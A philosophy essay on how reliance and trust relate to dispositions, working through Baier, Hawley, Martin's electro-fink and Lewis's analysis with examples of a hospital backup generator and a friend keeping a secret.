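# Dispositions and trust: when a trusted person or system is reliable and when it only appears so

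## Reliance, trust and dispositions

A disposition is a property that concerns how a thing would behave in certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and it is fragile even if no one ever does. Philosophers have also given dispositional accounts of colours and mental states, and some count trustworthiness as a disposition. Dispositions matter to trust because people who depend on a friend or a machine often care most about behaviour they have not seen yet, such as what the friend would do under pressure.

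Moral philosophers were late to treat trust as a subject of its own. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier searched the tradition for a general account of trust and found only scattered remarks, such as Locke's on trust in governments. Much of the later debate starts from her article. The literature on dispositions developed separately, among philosophers who wanted to know how an object can have a property that concerns merely possible events. The notion of reliance connects the two subjects.

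### Reliance

To rely on a person or thing is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. Suppose the staff of a small hospital rely on a diesel generator to supply power when the mains fails. They schedule operations for stormy evenings and make no other arrangement for backup power. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold that someone who relies on another person assumes that the other has a certain disposition, and acts on that assumption. Their account also fits the generator, because the staff schedule operations on the assumption that it is disposed to start when needed.

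The assumption need not amount to a belief. Richard Holton, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows here, holds that relying on something happening only requires planning on it, and a person can plan on something she half doubts. A hospital manager who suspects that the generator is wearing out may still rely on it because she has no money for another. Practical reasons like hers do not seem to be reasons for trust. Having no other babysitter is a reason to leave a child with this one, but not a reason to trust her. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats this contrast as a puzzle, since philosophers commonly think that trust involves reliance.

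Holton's wording is about an event, while McGeer and Pettit's is about the party relied on, and the difference matters. If the mains power holds all winter, someone who planned only on the lights staying on got what they expected. The staff assumed that the generator itself would work if needed, and that may have been false for months, because its engine could have seized without affecting the lights.

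### What trust adds

People often keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to shop still buy food there. They may rely on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but neither kind of reliance is yet trust.

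She distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. The trusting, she writes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

Ann's friend has told her in confidence that he is seriously ill, and he trusts her to keep the secret. If she tells their colleagues, he can fairly feel betrayed, whereas nobody can fairly feel betrayed by a generator that does not start. The hospital manager might feel let down by the firm that signed for its maintenance, but in that case she had trusted the firm, not the generator. The philosopher Karen Jones says that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of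 Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

The betrayal test may not fit every case. Some parents lend a teenager the family car, believing that he may well abuse the favour but hoping the gesture will make him more responsible over time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If he does abuse it, his parents will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust lists it as a possible exception. The example is at least awkward for anyone who defines trust partly by betrayal, though one could reply that the parents are only pretending to trust, or trusting in hope of a result.

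The philosopher Katherine Hawley illustrated the same distinction with an example retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities, and a colleague eats the leftovers. She relies on his leftovers but does not trust him to feed her, and she has no complaint on the day he gets the quantities right. Hawley then changes the case. The two enjoy eating together, he describes what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. To the extent that this involves a commitment on his part, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if he brings nothing and she goes hungry.

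The food and her dependence on it may be the same in both versions, but the commitment is new, and Hawley defines trust by it. Trusting someone to do something means believing that he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to meet it. The commitment can be tacit. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a best friend who never promised support in hard times but would betray the friendship by staying away. Where no commitment exists, trust is out of place. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines trusting a colleague to remind her of a meeting and feeling cross when no reminder comes. The fault would be Hawley's, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her.

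Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by saying that trust involves relying on the other person's good will. Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Other critics point out that people trust strangers without presuming that the strangers have any good will. Hawley's account of trust does not depend on the trusted person's motives.

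The two views differ on a case in which Ann overhears her friend's secret while he is on the telephone and has promised him nothing. On Hawley's view, he can trust her to keep quiet only if he thinks their friendship already commits her to it; otherwise he is merely relying on her. On Baier's view, he can trust her as long as he counts on her good will, and Baier explicitly allows for trust that the trusted person doesn't know about. Intuitions about this case probably vary, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter.

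Some philosophers accept a less demanding notion of trust. Paul Faulkner recognises a "predictive" trust, which consists of reliance and a belief that the other party will do what it is relied on to do. He counts this as genuine trust even though it can be disappointed but not betrayed. Theorists who think of trust as an assessment of risk do not try to separate it from reliance.

Most of the philosophers in this dispute think trust is reliance plus a further attitude, but they disagree about what that attitude is. If McGeer and Pettit are right, the reliance involves an assumption about how the other party is disposed to behave. That assumption can be false even when the trust is sincere. Ann's friend can have the attitude of trust toward her whether or not Ann has the property of being trustworthy.

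### Stimulus, manifestation and causal basis

To say that something has a disposition is to say, at least roughly, what it would do and when. The stimulus condition is the condition in which we expect the disposition to show itself, and the manifestation is the behaviour that shows it. For a fragile glass, the stimulus condition is being struck and the manifestation is breaking.

Everyday words for dispositions tend to leave both the stimulus and the manifestation vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that it is hard to say what "fragile" covers. Shattering and cracking surely count as manifestations, but it is less clear that splintering does, or the collapse of a house of cards. Striking is a stimulus, and perhaps twisting and shaking are too. Philosophers therefore distinguish conventional dispositions, which a plain word such as "fragile" expresses,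 from canonical ones, which name the stimulus and the manifestation explicitly, as in "the disposition to break in response to being struck". "Reliable" and "trustworthy" leave even more open than "fragile" does. A salesman who calls a generator reliable has not yet said what it would do, or in what conditions.

The causal basis of a disposition is the underlying property that, together with the stimulus, produces the manifestation. In the glass, it is the molecular structure. In a live electrical wire, which is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, it is something like the presence of free electrons. Having a causal basis makes dispositions, which Nelson Goodman called "ethereal", somewhat less strange. A fragile glass's molecular structure is as much a present fact about it as its size, even though the glass can seem to differ from a sturdy one only in what might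 happen to it.

The stimulus condition for the generator's disposition is a mains failure, and the manifestation is that the generator starts and powers the wards. The causal basis is plausibly a control unit that detects the loss of voltage, a charged battery to turn the engine over, a working engine, and fuel.

For Ann, the stimulus is a chance to tell the secret. A colleague asks her what is wrong with her friend, or people at lunch start talking about him and she would rather enjoy being the one who knows. The manifestation is that she keeps the secret, by saying nothing or changing the subject. The causal basis is psychological and harder to be sure of. It presumably includes her concern for her friend and her belief that she has given her word. She must also remember which things he told her in confidence and have enough self-control not to repeat them, since good will alone would not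 be enough. Hawley stresses that trustworthiness takes knowledge, competence and self-control, and that "terribly nice" people who promise more than they can manage are untrustworthy in their own way.

Ann's case is less tidy than the generator's, partly because she has some discretion. Baier observes that a person who confides in a friend leaves it partly to the friend to judge how to receive the confidence and, unless the friend is sworn to absolute secrecy, when to share it. If Ann's friend collapses and a paramedic asks whether he has any illness, she can answer without betraying him. The manifestation of her disposition is therefore not always silence, and nobody could list in advance every occasion on which she ought to speak. In a later set of lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) says that trustworthiness "is not just mechanical dependability".

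The case is also untidy because keeping a secret is largely a matter of not doing something. On most days nobody asks Ann about her friend, and she says nothing about him. From the outside this looks the same as keeping his secret, but the stimulus has not occurred, so her silence does not manifest any disposition. Her friend can learn about as little from it as the hospital can from a generator that stands idle while the mains is on.

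### Dispositions and track records

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has, so an object may never show a disposition it has. A glass that stays in a cupboard until it is melted down for recycling was fragile the whole time, even though it never broke.

Early attempts to define dispositional words by observable tests had difficulty with this fact. In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for "soluble": if something is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule determines whether a sugar lump dropped into tea is soluble, but not whether a lump still in the bowl is. Carnap accepted this, but many others found it a serious problem, since the lump in the bowl is surely soluble too.

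A hospital generator that has never been through a power cut is like the sugar lump still in the bowl. If a track record is the proportion of past successes, the generator has none, because it has never been needed. It may still be an excellent generator, and the hospital wants to know before the first power cut whether it is.

A good record does not guarantee the disposition either. The generator might have supplied power in all six mains failures since the engineers installed it and still lack the disposition. A fuel line might have corroded since the last failure, so that the generator would no longer start. Or all six power cuts might have come in summer, and the ageing battery could never have started a cold engine in January. Or an engineer might have been in the basement each time and started the machine by hand, so the six successes had little to do with the control unit that everyone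 upstairs is counting on. The disposition concerns what would happen on occasions outside the record, including some that will never come. The record is evidence, often the best that anyone has, but how good it is depends on why the successes happened.

Even predictable good behaviour can come from the wrong source. Baier describes a wife who can count on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and he knows that she has reliable spies. Her expectation is well founded, but it depends on this threat and gives her no reason to think that he would be faithful if she lost the money and the spies.

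The philosopher Edward Hinchman argues that a person can do what another trusted her to do and still betray the trust. She may do it only because someone coerces her, or she may have forgotten the trust and be firmly disposed not to do it if she remembered. For example, Ann might have forgotten that her friend asked her to keep a secret, and would tell everyone out of spite if she remembered. As long as she says nothing, her friend is not disappointed, but what he assumes about her is false.

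Philosophers of dispositions have studied such mismatches, and the reverse case in which a thing has a disposition but fails to show it, under the names of masks, finks and mimics. Ann's friend and the hospital manager are in an ordinary situation, with at most some past behaviour and some expectation about future behaviour to go on. Both need to know when good behaviour, past or expected, shows that the trusted party really has the disposition they attribute to it.

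## Four ways in which behaviour and disposition come apart

### The simple conditional analysis

If the hospital manager somehow knew that her generator would supply power in a mains failure, she might think this settled whether it was disposed to do so. Philosophers turned this thought into a definition, the simple conditional analysis, which holds that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine as explicit supporters, and Lewis (1997) wrote in *Finkish Dispositions* that philosophers all used to believe something like this.

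The analysis is attractive because it settles the case of the sugar lump, which Carnap's rule left undecided. A lump still in the bowl counts as soluble because it would dissolve if someone dropped it into tea. The analysis also makes dispositions less mysterious, since on this view being fragile is just a matter of what would happen in certain conditions.

But what would happen depends on the surroundings. On the standard account of such conditionals, which Vetter sets out in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, "the glass would break if someone struck it" is true if the glass breaks in all the possible situations closest to the actual one in which someone strikes it. If the glass is in a padded box, it is still in the box in those closest situations. This causes most of the trouble with the analysis, because we usually think of fragility as a fact about the glass and not about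 the box.

### Martin's wire

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994, although Lewis reports that it had long been folklore. Martin imagines a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing touches the wire, it is dead, so it lacks the disposition that a live wire has. Yet the conditional is true, because current would flow if a conductor touched the wire. The machine changes the wire itself by giving it the causal basis it lacked.

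Martin then sets the machine to a "reverse cycle", in which the wire is live but the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire has the disposition even though the conditional is false. Again the machine acts on the wire, this time by removing the disposition's causal basis.

Authors use the labels inconsistently. In Martin's account, which Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions*, the plain electro-fink gives the wire a disposition and the reverse cycle removes one. Other authors swap the two, and Lewis uses "finkish" mainly for dispositions that vanish when tested.

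Lewis argues that the reverse cycle can work as a counterexample even if the machine takes a moment to react and some current flows first, because many dispositions need time to show themselves. One is a live wire's disposition to carry enough current for long enough to electrocute someone. A sensitive circuit breaker could cut the current part-way through, and the person would survive. Lewis admits that the wire's disposition to begin conducting does show itself in this case, but the disposition to electrocute does not, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Many houses have circuit breakers, so the example doesn't rely on our intuitions about a machine that reacts instantly, which are perhaps worth little because we know of no such machine.

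### Packing and antidotes

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different way for a disposition to stay hidden. Someone packs a fragile glass in protective material. If a parcel handler struck it, it would not break, so the conditional is false, but the glass seems as fragile as before. The packing interrupts the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the breaking, and leaves the glass's molecular structure unchanged. Johnston says that the packing masks the disposition, and Bird calls such a thing an antidote. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes Bird's definition of an antidote as something that breaks the causal chain leading to the response. For example, someone who swallows a poison and then its antidote survives, even though the poison was still poisonous.

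In *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, Schrenk retells a larger example from Bird. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction. When the radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism pushes boron rods into the pile. The rods absorb the radiation and prevent the catastrophe, but the uranium still has the disposition.

A mask and a reverse-cycle fink both prevent a disposition from showing itself. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that the difference between them matters for explanation and prediction, though some philosophers see no need to distinguish them. A glass that survived a fall because of its packing will probably break if someone drops it unpacked tomorrow. If it survived because something toughened it at the moment of impact, it may well survive tomorrow's fall too.

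### The Hater of Styrofoam

Lewis's example of a mimic, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam is within earshot, and whenever he hears that sound he comes and tears the dish apart. So the conditional "if the dish were struck, it would break" is true. But styrofoam dishes are not fragile, and most philosophers who discuss the case conclude that the dish lacks the disposition to break when struck. The man breaks the dish himself without ever making it fragile, and the way he does so has little to do with what the dish is like.

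Lewis was less sure about the verdict than the people who use his example. He was willing to say that the dishes are "disposed to end up broken if struck", but he thought they lacked a disposition to break by the direct process through which fragile things normally break. He claimed to have no idea whether calling them fragile would be false or merely misleading. For contrast, he described a virus that disables its victim's defences, allowing other infections to kill the victim. This is a slightly simplified description of HIV, which we certainly call lethal. So some words for dispositions require a particular process between stimulus and manifestation, and others do not. Anyone who describes a machine or a person as reliable ought to be able to say which kind of word they are using, but I doubt that many people have thought about it.

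### The generator in four kinds of trouble

The generator's disposition to power the wards in a mains failure can suffer from all of these interferers, without any sorcery.

Suppose that snow has blocked the engine's air intake, but the control unit, battery and engine all work and the tank is full. If the mains failed now, the engine would turn over and then stall for lack of air, and the wards would stay dark. The snow is a mask because it interferes with starting without changing the machine itself. A porter could fix the problem in five minutes by shovelling the snow away.

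Suppose that the grille is clear but the wiring has a fault, so that every mains failure sends a surge into the starter motor and burns it out. Until the mains fails, the generator has everything it needs to start. The surge is a reverse-cycle fink, because it destroys part of the causal basis just when the hospital needs it. Engineers could fit a new starter after every power cut, and each time they would have a sound generator that would fail in the next one. After a failed start under snow, by contrast, they would find nothing broken.

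In the third version, the fuel pump has seized and the engine cannot run. A technician with a spare pump sleeps in the next room. He is paid for each emergency repair, so he never replaces the pump in advance, but if the mains failed he would have the engine running before the emergency lamps ran down. He is a fink because the generator lacks the disposition now, but his repair would give it that disposition just in time.

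In the last version, the contractor has fraudulently sold an engine that is beyond repair as sound. The engine in a diesel generator normally turns an alternator, which produces the electricity. Here, a battery-driven motor that the contractor has hidden behind the wall turns the alternator's shaft whenever the mains fails, so the lights would come on without the engine moving. The motor is a mimic, and does for the broken engine roughly what the Hater does for the dish. So does the engineer who was in the basement during all six power cuts and started the machine by hand.

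The technician and the hidden motor would both keep the lights on tonight, but the technician leaves a working generator, while the motor leaves a dead engine and flat batteries. Lewis's question about routes also applies here. The staff might say that the fraudulent generator was disposed to supply current if they meant only that current would come out of the machine, but it is plainly not disposed to do so if they meant that the engine would run for three days on a full tank.

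### The same four with Ann

Ann's disposition to keep her friend's secret can meet the same four kinds of trouble.

Suppose a colleague drives Ann home from the dentist while she is still groggy from the anaesthetic. He asks what is wrong with her friend, and she tells him everything. She cares about her friend as much as she did that morning and has not taken back her promise, but the drug masks both by keeping them from having their usual effect. Turyn (2026) argues similarly, in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, that the neuroscientists in a famous puzzle about free will mask a person's rational abilities when they manipulate his reasoning. The anaesthetic, unlike the snow, is inside Ann, and philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can interfere with its dispositions.

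A reverse-cycle fink would have to change Ann herself. Perhaps the only person who will ever ask about her friend is a colleague who first tells her, falsely, that the friend has been mocking her for months. She believes him and stops being loyal before he asks. Some readers will say that if one lie could do this, Ann was never disposed to keep the secret. Some philosophers have the same reaction to the wire.

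For the other two cases, suppose Ann would happily tell the friend's secret. In the first, her sister always sits beside her at lunch and, as soon as the friend's name comes up, reminds Ann how much harm the gossip would do him. Ann is ashamed and sincerely resolves to keep quiet, so the sister is a fink. In the second, the sister talks over Ann every time, and Ann never gets the story out. Here the sister is a mimic, because Ann's attitude to the secret has not changed.

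The wife's threat in Baier's example also looks like a mimic, since it makes the husband act as a faithful man would. If it frightened him into genuine devotion whenever he was tempted, it would be closer to a fink.

### Two errors, and what they mean for reliance

The four generators fall into two of the four boxes below. In the other two boxes behaviour and disposition agree.

| | It would supply power if the mains failed | It would not supply power if the mains failed |
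|---|---|---|
| **Disposition present** | A sound generator with nothing in its way | Snow over the air grille (mask); a surge that burns out the starter (reverse-cycle fink) |
| **Disposition absent** | A technician who repairs it at once (fink); a hidden motor that turns the alternator (mimic) | A dead generator with nobody to help |

Someone who judges the disposition by the behaviour will be wrong in the two mixed boxes. She will think the fraudulent generator has the disposition because the lights came on. She will think the snowed-in generator lacks it because the lights stayed off, and may order an expensive replacement when she only needed to clear the snow. People make both mistakes about each other. One man may never confide in Ann again after hearing that she talked after the dentist, while another may tell her all his secrets because none has got out so far.

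I think the manager can sensibly rely on the generator even if it lacks the disposition to supply power. Suppose she knows that the technician in the next room is never away, and she has seen him do the repair in the dark. She can then reasonably schedule operations on the assumption that the generator will supply power. Conversely, if the porter has told her about the snow and nobody has cleared it, she would be reckless to let a surgeon begin, even though the generator is in as good condition as when it was delivered. Her plans depend on whether the lights will stay on, and in both cases she has excellent evidence about that.

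On McGeer and Pettit's account of reliance, one could object that this manager is really relying on the technician. That may be the better description, and it would help her plan for his absence. She needs to know about the disposition for much the same reason. Unlike a prediction about tonight, it helps her work out what would happen if the technician left or the snow melted.

The two questions are even more distinct when trust is involved. If the sister talks over Ann at lunch before she can reveal the friend's secret, the secret is safe, but his trust in Ann is still misplaced. Even if he has every reason to trust Ann, she might reveal the secret without meaning to while coming round from the anaesthetic, so he has an equally good reason to keep inquisitive colleagues out of the car.

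### Is the packed glass disposed to break?

All of this assumes that the snowed-in generator has the disposition. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny the corresponding claim about the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a glass in packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. The simple conditional analysis gives the same two results, since the glass would not break if someone struck it as it is, and would break if someone struck it unpacked. On their view, then, the packed glass is not a counterexample to that analysis.

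The same treatment works for the other cases. With the Hater nearby, the dish is disposed to break when struck, but not to break when struck in his absence. The dead wire attached to the electro-fink is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it. In general, one can distinguish a disposition to break when struck from a disposition to break when struck in the absence of every interferer, and match each with its own conditional. The table above then has no mixed boxes. For example, the snowed-in generator is not disposed to supply power when the mains fails, but it is disposed to do so when the mains fails and the grille is clear.

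Some people say that poisons are disposed to kill and that antidotes mask the disposition. Others say that poisons are disposed to kill when swallowed without an antidote. Lewis suspected that this dispute was only about styles of book-keeping. Both sides know what will happen to someone who swallows a poison, with or without an antidote. A hospital manager might prefer the second way of talking. If she asks whether the generator is disposed to power the wards tonight, "yes, but snow is masking the disposition" is unhelpful because it begins with "yes" even though the snow will stop the generator from powering them.

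Hájek agrees with the defence that the wire on the reverse cycle is not disposed to conduct when touched, because the machine would prevent it from conducting, but he thinks the wire is still live. In his view, the mistake was to assume that "live" means "disposed to conduct when touched by a conductor", a phrase that hardly anyone uses outside philosophy. He thinks the simple analysis is correct for this technical phrase, despite Martin's examples, but not for the ordinary word, which he presumes is what people mainly wanted to understand. By the same reasoning, the hospital staff could call the snowed-in generator reliable while denying that it is disposed to power the wards tonight.

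Lewis argues against making dispositions depend on the surroundings in this way. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one glass and would cast a spell to toughen it the instant anyone struck it. The glass is a perfect duplicate of the others from its production line. Since the others are disposed to break if struck, so is the sorcerer's. This argument assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, which Hájek rejects. He says that the match in his kitchen is disposed to light but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not.

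The phrase "in the absence of every interferer" also raises a difficulty. Gravel in the fuel, a flooded basement and a rag in the exhaust pipe would all stop the generator, and nobody could finish the list. Martin had already noticed that the only thing such items have in common is that they keep the disposition from showing itself. If we describe them that way, a generator is disposed to start if it would start provided nothing prevented its disposition to start from showing, which is circular. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* makes this objection to both Choi and Gundersen. Choi builds the exclusions into the meaning of words like "fragile" and concedes that spelling them out is hard. Gundersen requires the conditional to hold only in standard or sufficiently nearby environments, and he leaves "standard" unexplained. I find this objection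 strong against anyone who wants to define dispositions in other terms. It is weaker against someone who only wants to know whether the packed glass is disposed to break, because in practice we often know which interferers are present without a complete list.

### Achilles' heels

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raised an objection that does not depend on packing, sorcerers or anything else outside the object. They call the tactic of adding conditions "getting specific". On this approach, when we call something fragile in a given conversation, we ascribe a very precise disposition to it. Their example is the disposition to break when dropped on Earth from one metre, through a substance of a stated density, onto a solid surface of a stated hardness. These conditions describe a normal fall, so they are meant to rule out the odd situations in which masks and mimics occur.

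A very sturdy block of concrete may have one weak spot, its Achilles' heel. In the passage that Vetter quotes, an "amazing chain reaction" will break the block if it lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. That fall may be entirely normal, and may even be the one that the precise disposition describes. Anyone who means that precise disposition by "fragile" then has to call the block fragile, although nobody would call it that in any conversation. Adding "in the absence of interferers" does not help either, because nothing is interfering with the block.

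Conversely, a delicate crystal glass may be disposed to break in almost any fall, yet would survive one at an exact angle onto an exact point. If "fragile" ever meant only "disposed to break in that particular fall", the glass would count as sturdy, which is absurd.

The generator can illustrate both cases. A broken-down generator might start only if its shaft had stopped at one particular angle and the basement was at exactly 21 degrees. A salesman who said it would start under those conditions would be telling the truth, but they would hold in only one mains failure in ten thousand, and the generator would still be unreliable. An excellent generator might have a control unit that restarts itself for two seconds every Sunday night, and the engine would not start if the mains failed during those two seconds. We would still call that generator reliable, though someone might want to look at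 the control unit.

Manley and Wasserman conclude that no single conditional, however precise, captures what we mean by an ordinary word for a disposition. They argue that a fragile thing must have many precise dispositions, since one is not enough and having all of them is not necessary. Choi has replied, and the argument continues. But I think Manley and Wasserman's examples show that the question "would it work if the mains failed?" is unclear until we know which mains failures the speaker means, and that a single success or failure can come from an untypical mains failure.

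### Masks that only lower the odds

So far each generator either would supply power or would not, but real generators, like real glasses, are seldom so definite. Hájek considers an ordinary glass that has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck. It is fragile, and disposed to break when struck, but he denies that it *would* break if struck, because it might not. If it survived a blow, we would say that it was lucky, not that it had been sturdy all along. No fink or packing is involved, and he thinks that most fragile things are like this. Choi, by contrast, accepts that a thing disposed to break when struck must break if struck, which may mean that hardly anything is fragile.

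An interferer can also block a disposition only partly. A lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat but lets some out. Bubble wrap might lower a glass's chance of breaking from 100 per cent to 10, or it might make the glass chip instead of shatter. Turyn therefore proposes that something masks a disposition if it makes the disposition less likely to manifest or makes it manifest less fully. On this definition, a disposition can manifest while it is masked.

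On Turyn's account, bubble wrap can mask a glass's fragility even if the glass breaks. Turyn grants that we might say otherwise when explaining one particular breakage. But suppose that two identical glasses in identical wrapping each have a 50 per cent chance of breaking, and that someone drops both in exactly the same conditions. One breaks and the other does not. If a mask had to succeed to be a mask, the wrapping would have masked the fragility of only one glass, although the two did not differ before the fall. We could also never know beforehand whether a glass was masked, and that is usually when we want to know.

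The proposal has to distinguish masking from chance, since a disposition can fail to show itself even when nothing masks it. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails, which had a 50 per cent chance of showing itself. To identify a mask, we have to compare how likely the disposition is to show itself with and without the suspected mask, and we cannot make that comparison from a single toss or a single fall.

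Chance is also a problem for attempts to specify the conditions in more detail. If the laws of nature are not deterministic, even a complete description of the fall, including the floor and air, may leave some chance that the glass survives. Turyn concludes that adding detail cannot remove all the awkward cases, and that we may as well admit that ordinary talk about dispositions was never completely specific.

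Suppose the snow covers only half of the grille. The generator would start in 99 mains failures out of 100 with a clear grille, but in only 70 with this much snow. Tonight the mains fails and the generator starts. The porter, who had been meaning to clear the snow, decides that it is harmless and leaves it there. On Turyn's account, the snow was masking the disposition even though the generator started, and the hospital was lucky. A mimic could be just as unreliable. If the hidden motor works in seven power cuts out of ten, the fraudulent generator and the snowed-in one would have much the same record over a winter, and someone who saw only the lights upstairs could not tell which one the hospital had.

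## Theories of what it takes to have a disposition

The staff cannot tell from the lights upstairs which generator the hospital has, and philosophers disagree about what they should check instead. Some say they should look inside the machine, and others say they should ask how it would perform in many possible power cuts.

### A basis that would do the work

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis keeps the conditional and adds the causal basis. Roughly, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B (one that any perfect duplicate would share) such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to M.

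The words "kept B" handle finks. In the generator with the wiring fault, B consists of the sound starter motor, battery, engine and so on. A mains failure would burn out the starter, so the generator would not keep B, but Lewis asks what would happen if it did. The starter would burn out if the mains failed, yet the wards would have power if the mains failed and the starter survived. The second supposition is more far-fetched, but we can still consider it. So this generator has the disposition, although it would fail if the mains failed tonight. The generator with the seized fuel pump lacks B and therefore lacks the disposition, however quickly the technician would repair it.

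Lewis reached his final wording by excluding bad choices of B. If he had required only that the thing would M if C were the case and it kept B, then B could be the green paint on the casing of the generator with the seized pump. That generator would supply power if the mains failed and it stayed green, because the technician would replace the pump. So B has to help cause the manifestation. Martin pointed out that B could then be the generator's good battery and engine, which it would keep through a power cut and which would help cause the power once the pump had been replaced. Lewis therefore requires B and the stimulus to form a cause that leaves out no relevant intrinsic property of the thing. The battery and engine fail this requirement because they leave out the pump.

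A shorter version would hold all of the thing's intrinsic properties fixed, which is too much. A glass that did not bend or vibrate at all when struck would not break. Likewise, a generator in which nothing changed could not turn its shaft.

If the faulty wiring belongs to the generator, then the generator has one intrinsic property that would make it start and another that would destroy the first. Lewis accepts the surprising consequence that such a thing is disposed in two opposite ways at once. Ann may be like this in the case where a colleague's lie turns her against her friend. If her readiness to believe such lies is part of her character, she is disposed both to keep the secret when someone asks and not to keep it, and her friend would want to know about both dispositions.

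On this analysis, someone deciding whether to rely on the generator should examine its parts, which an engineer can do without waiting for a power cut. The engineer must first know how the machine works, because the same disposition can have different bases in different things. A flat battery, for example, matters little in a generator that starts by compressed air. Lewis leaves open whether the disposition is the basis itself or the property of having some suitable basis.

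### Snow and hidden motors again

The analysis does less well with masks and mimics. Snow over the air grille changes no part of the generator, so in a mains failure the generator would keep B but still stall. By Lewis's formula, it therefore lacks the disposition. The fraudulent generator has a sound alternator, which would stay sound while the hidden motor turned it, and no other intrinsic property of the machine would help produce the current. By the same formula, it is therefore disposed to supply current.

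Lewis replies that such cases show only that we have described the stimulus or the manifestation carelessly. He would mention the antidote in defining a poison, and the hospital could likewise specify a mains failure with a clear grille as the stimulus and power from the generator's own engine as the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension between this reply and Lewis's assumption, in his argument against the simple conditional analysis, that dispositions are intrinsic. If the snowed-in generator is not disposed to start when the mains fails, but its perfect duplicate in a clean basement is, then this disposition is not intrinsic.

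In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser (2018) tries to deal with all the interferers at once. On his account, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B in virtue of which it would M if C were the case and B, C and M were "otherwise independent". They are otherwise independent when they depend on one another only in that C and B would interact directly to bring about M, which may change or destroy B, as breaking a glass destroys its structure.

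The surge is an extra link between the mains failure and the basis. Without it the generator would start, so the generator has the disposition. The hidden motor is an extra route from the mains failure to the power, and without the motor the wards would stay dark. Schlosser gives the same treatment to an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. The pot would break if someone struck it, but only because the blow would set off the grenade.

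The snow is harder to classify. Schlosser means his account to cover masks that are present by coincidence, so we should ask whether the generator would start if the snow did not prevent it. But he also allows that a basis may need suitable background conditions, and a diesel engine needs air. His definition does not distinguish a mask from a missing background condition. If an engine ran only in pure oxygen, someone could claim that ordinary air masks its disposition to start, but the engine would still be useless to a hospital. To reject the claim, we need some idea of the surroundings in which a generator ought to work.

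### Normal conditions

Many philosophers have added a clause about normal conditions to that idea. On their account, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if, in normal conditions, it would M if C were the case. Snow on the grille and motors behind the wall are not normal conditions, so the clause seems to exclude them.

However, "normal" cannot just mean "usual". Michael Fara, quoted in Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions*, observes that masks are everywhere. Street noise keeps tired people awake, and brakes stop rubber wheels from rolling downhill. In a mountain town, snow may cover the grille for half the year. Usual conditions can also produce the manifestation without the disposition. If the fraudulent contractor had put a hidden motor in every hospital in the region, dead generators would usually supply power there.

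Defining normal conditions as those in which nothing prevents the disposition from showing itself is circular in the same way as "in the absence of every interferer", and it makes the analysis empty. The analysis then means only that if the mains failed the generator would supply power, unless it didn't, which is also true of a crate of sand. Martin, Bird and Fara are among those who make this objection. Kroll explains how easy the circularity is to miss. When an antidote saves someone, we naturally say that the poison would normally have killed him. Asked why, we answer that the poison is disposed to kill. We have then used the disposition to decide what is normal, when the analysis was supposed to use normal conditions to explain the disposition.

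Some philosophers think the clause's risk of being empty is harmless, and others have tried to give it content. Andreas Hüttemann suggests asking what the thing would do in isolation. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, object that some dispositions depend on surroundings, such as a breathable atmosphere. A diesel engine, for example, needs air to run. Choi appeals to the conditions that count as ordinary for people who have the concept, but Friend and Kimpton-Nye think this depends too much on those people's minds.

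For a machine, that may not be much of a drawback, because its maker can list the conditions under which it will work, something friends rarely do for each other. The maker could promise that the generator will start between −15 and 40 degrees, with clean fuel and a clear air intake. This promise has content, because the generator could fail to start under those conditions. But it covers only those conditions, and a manager who relies on it still has to check whether her basement meets them.

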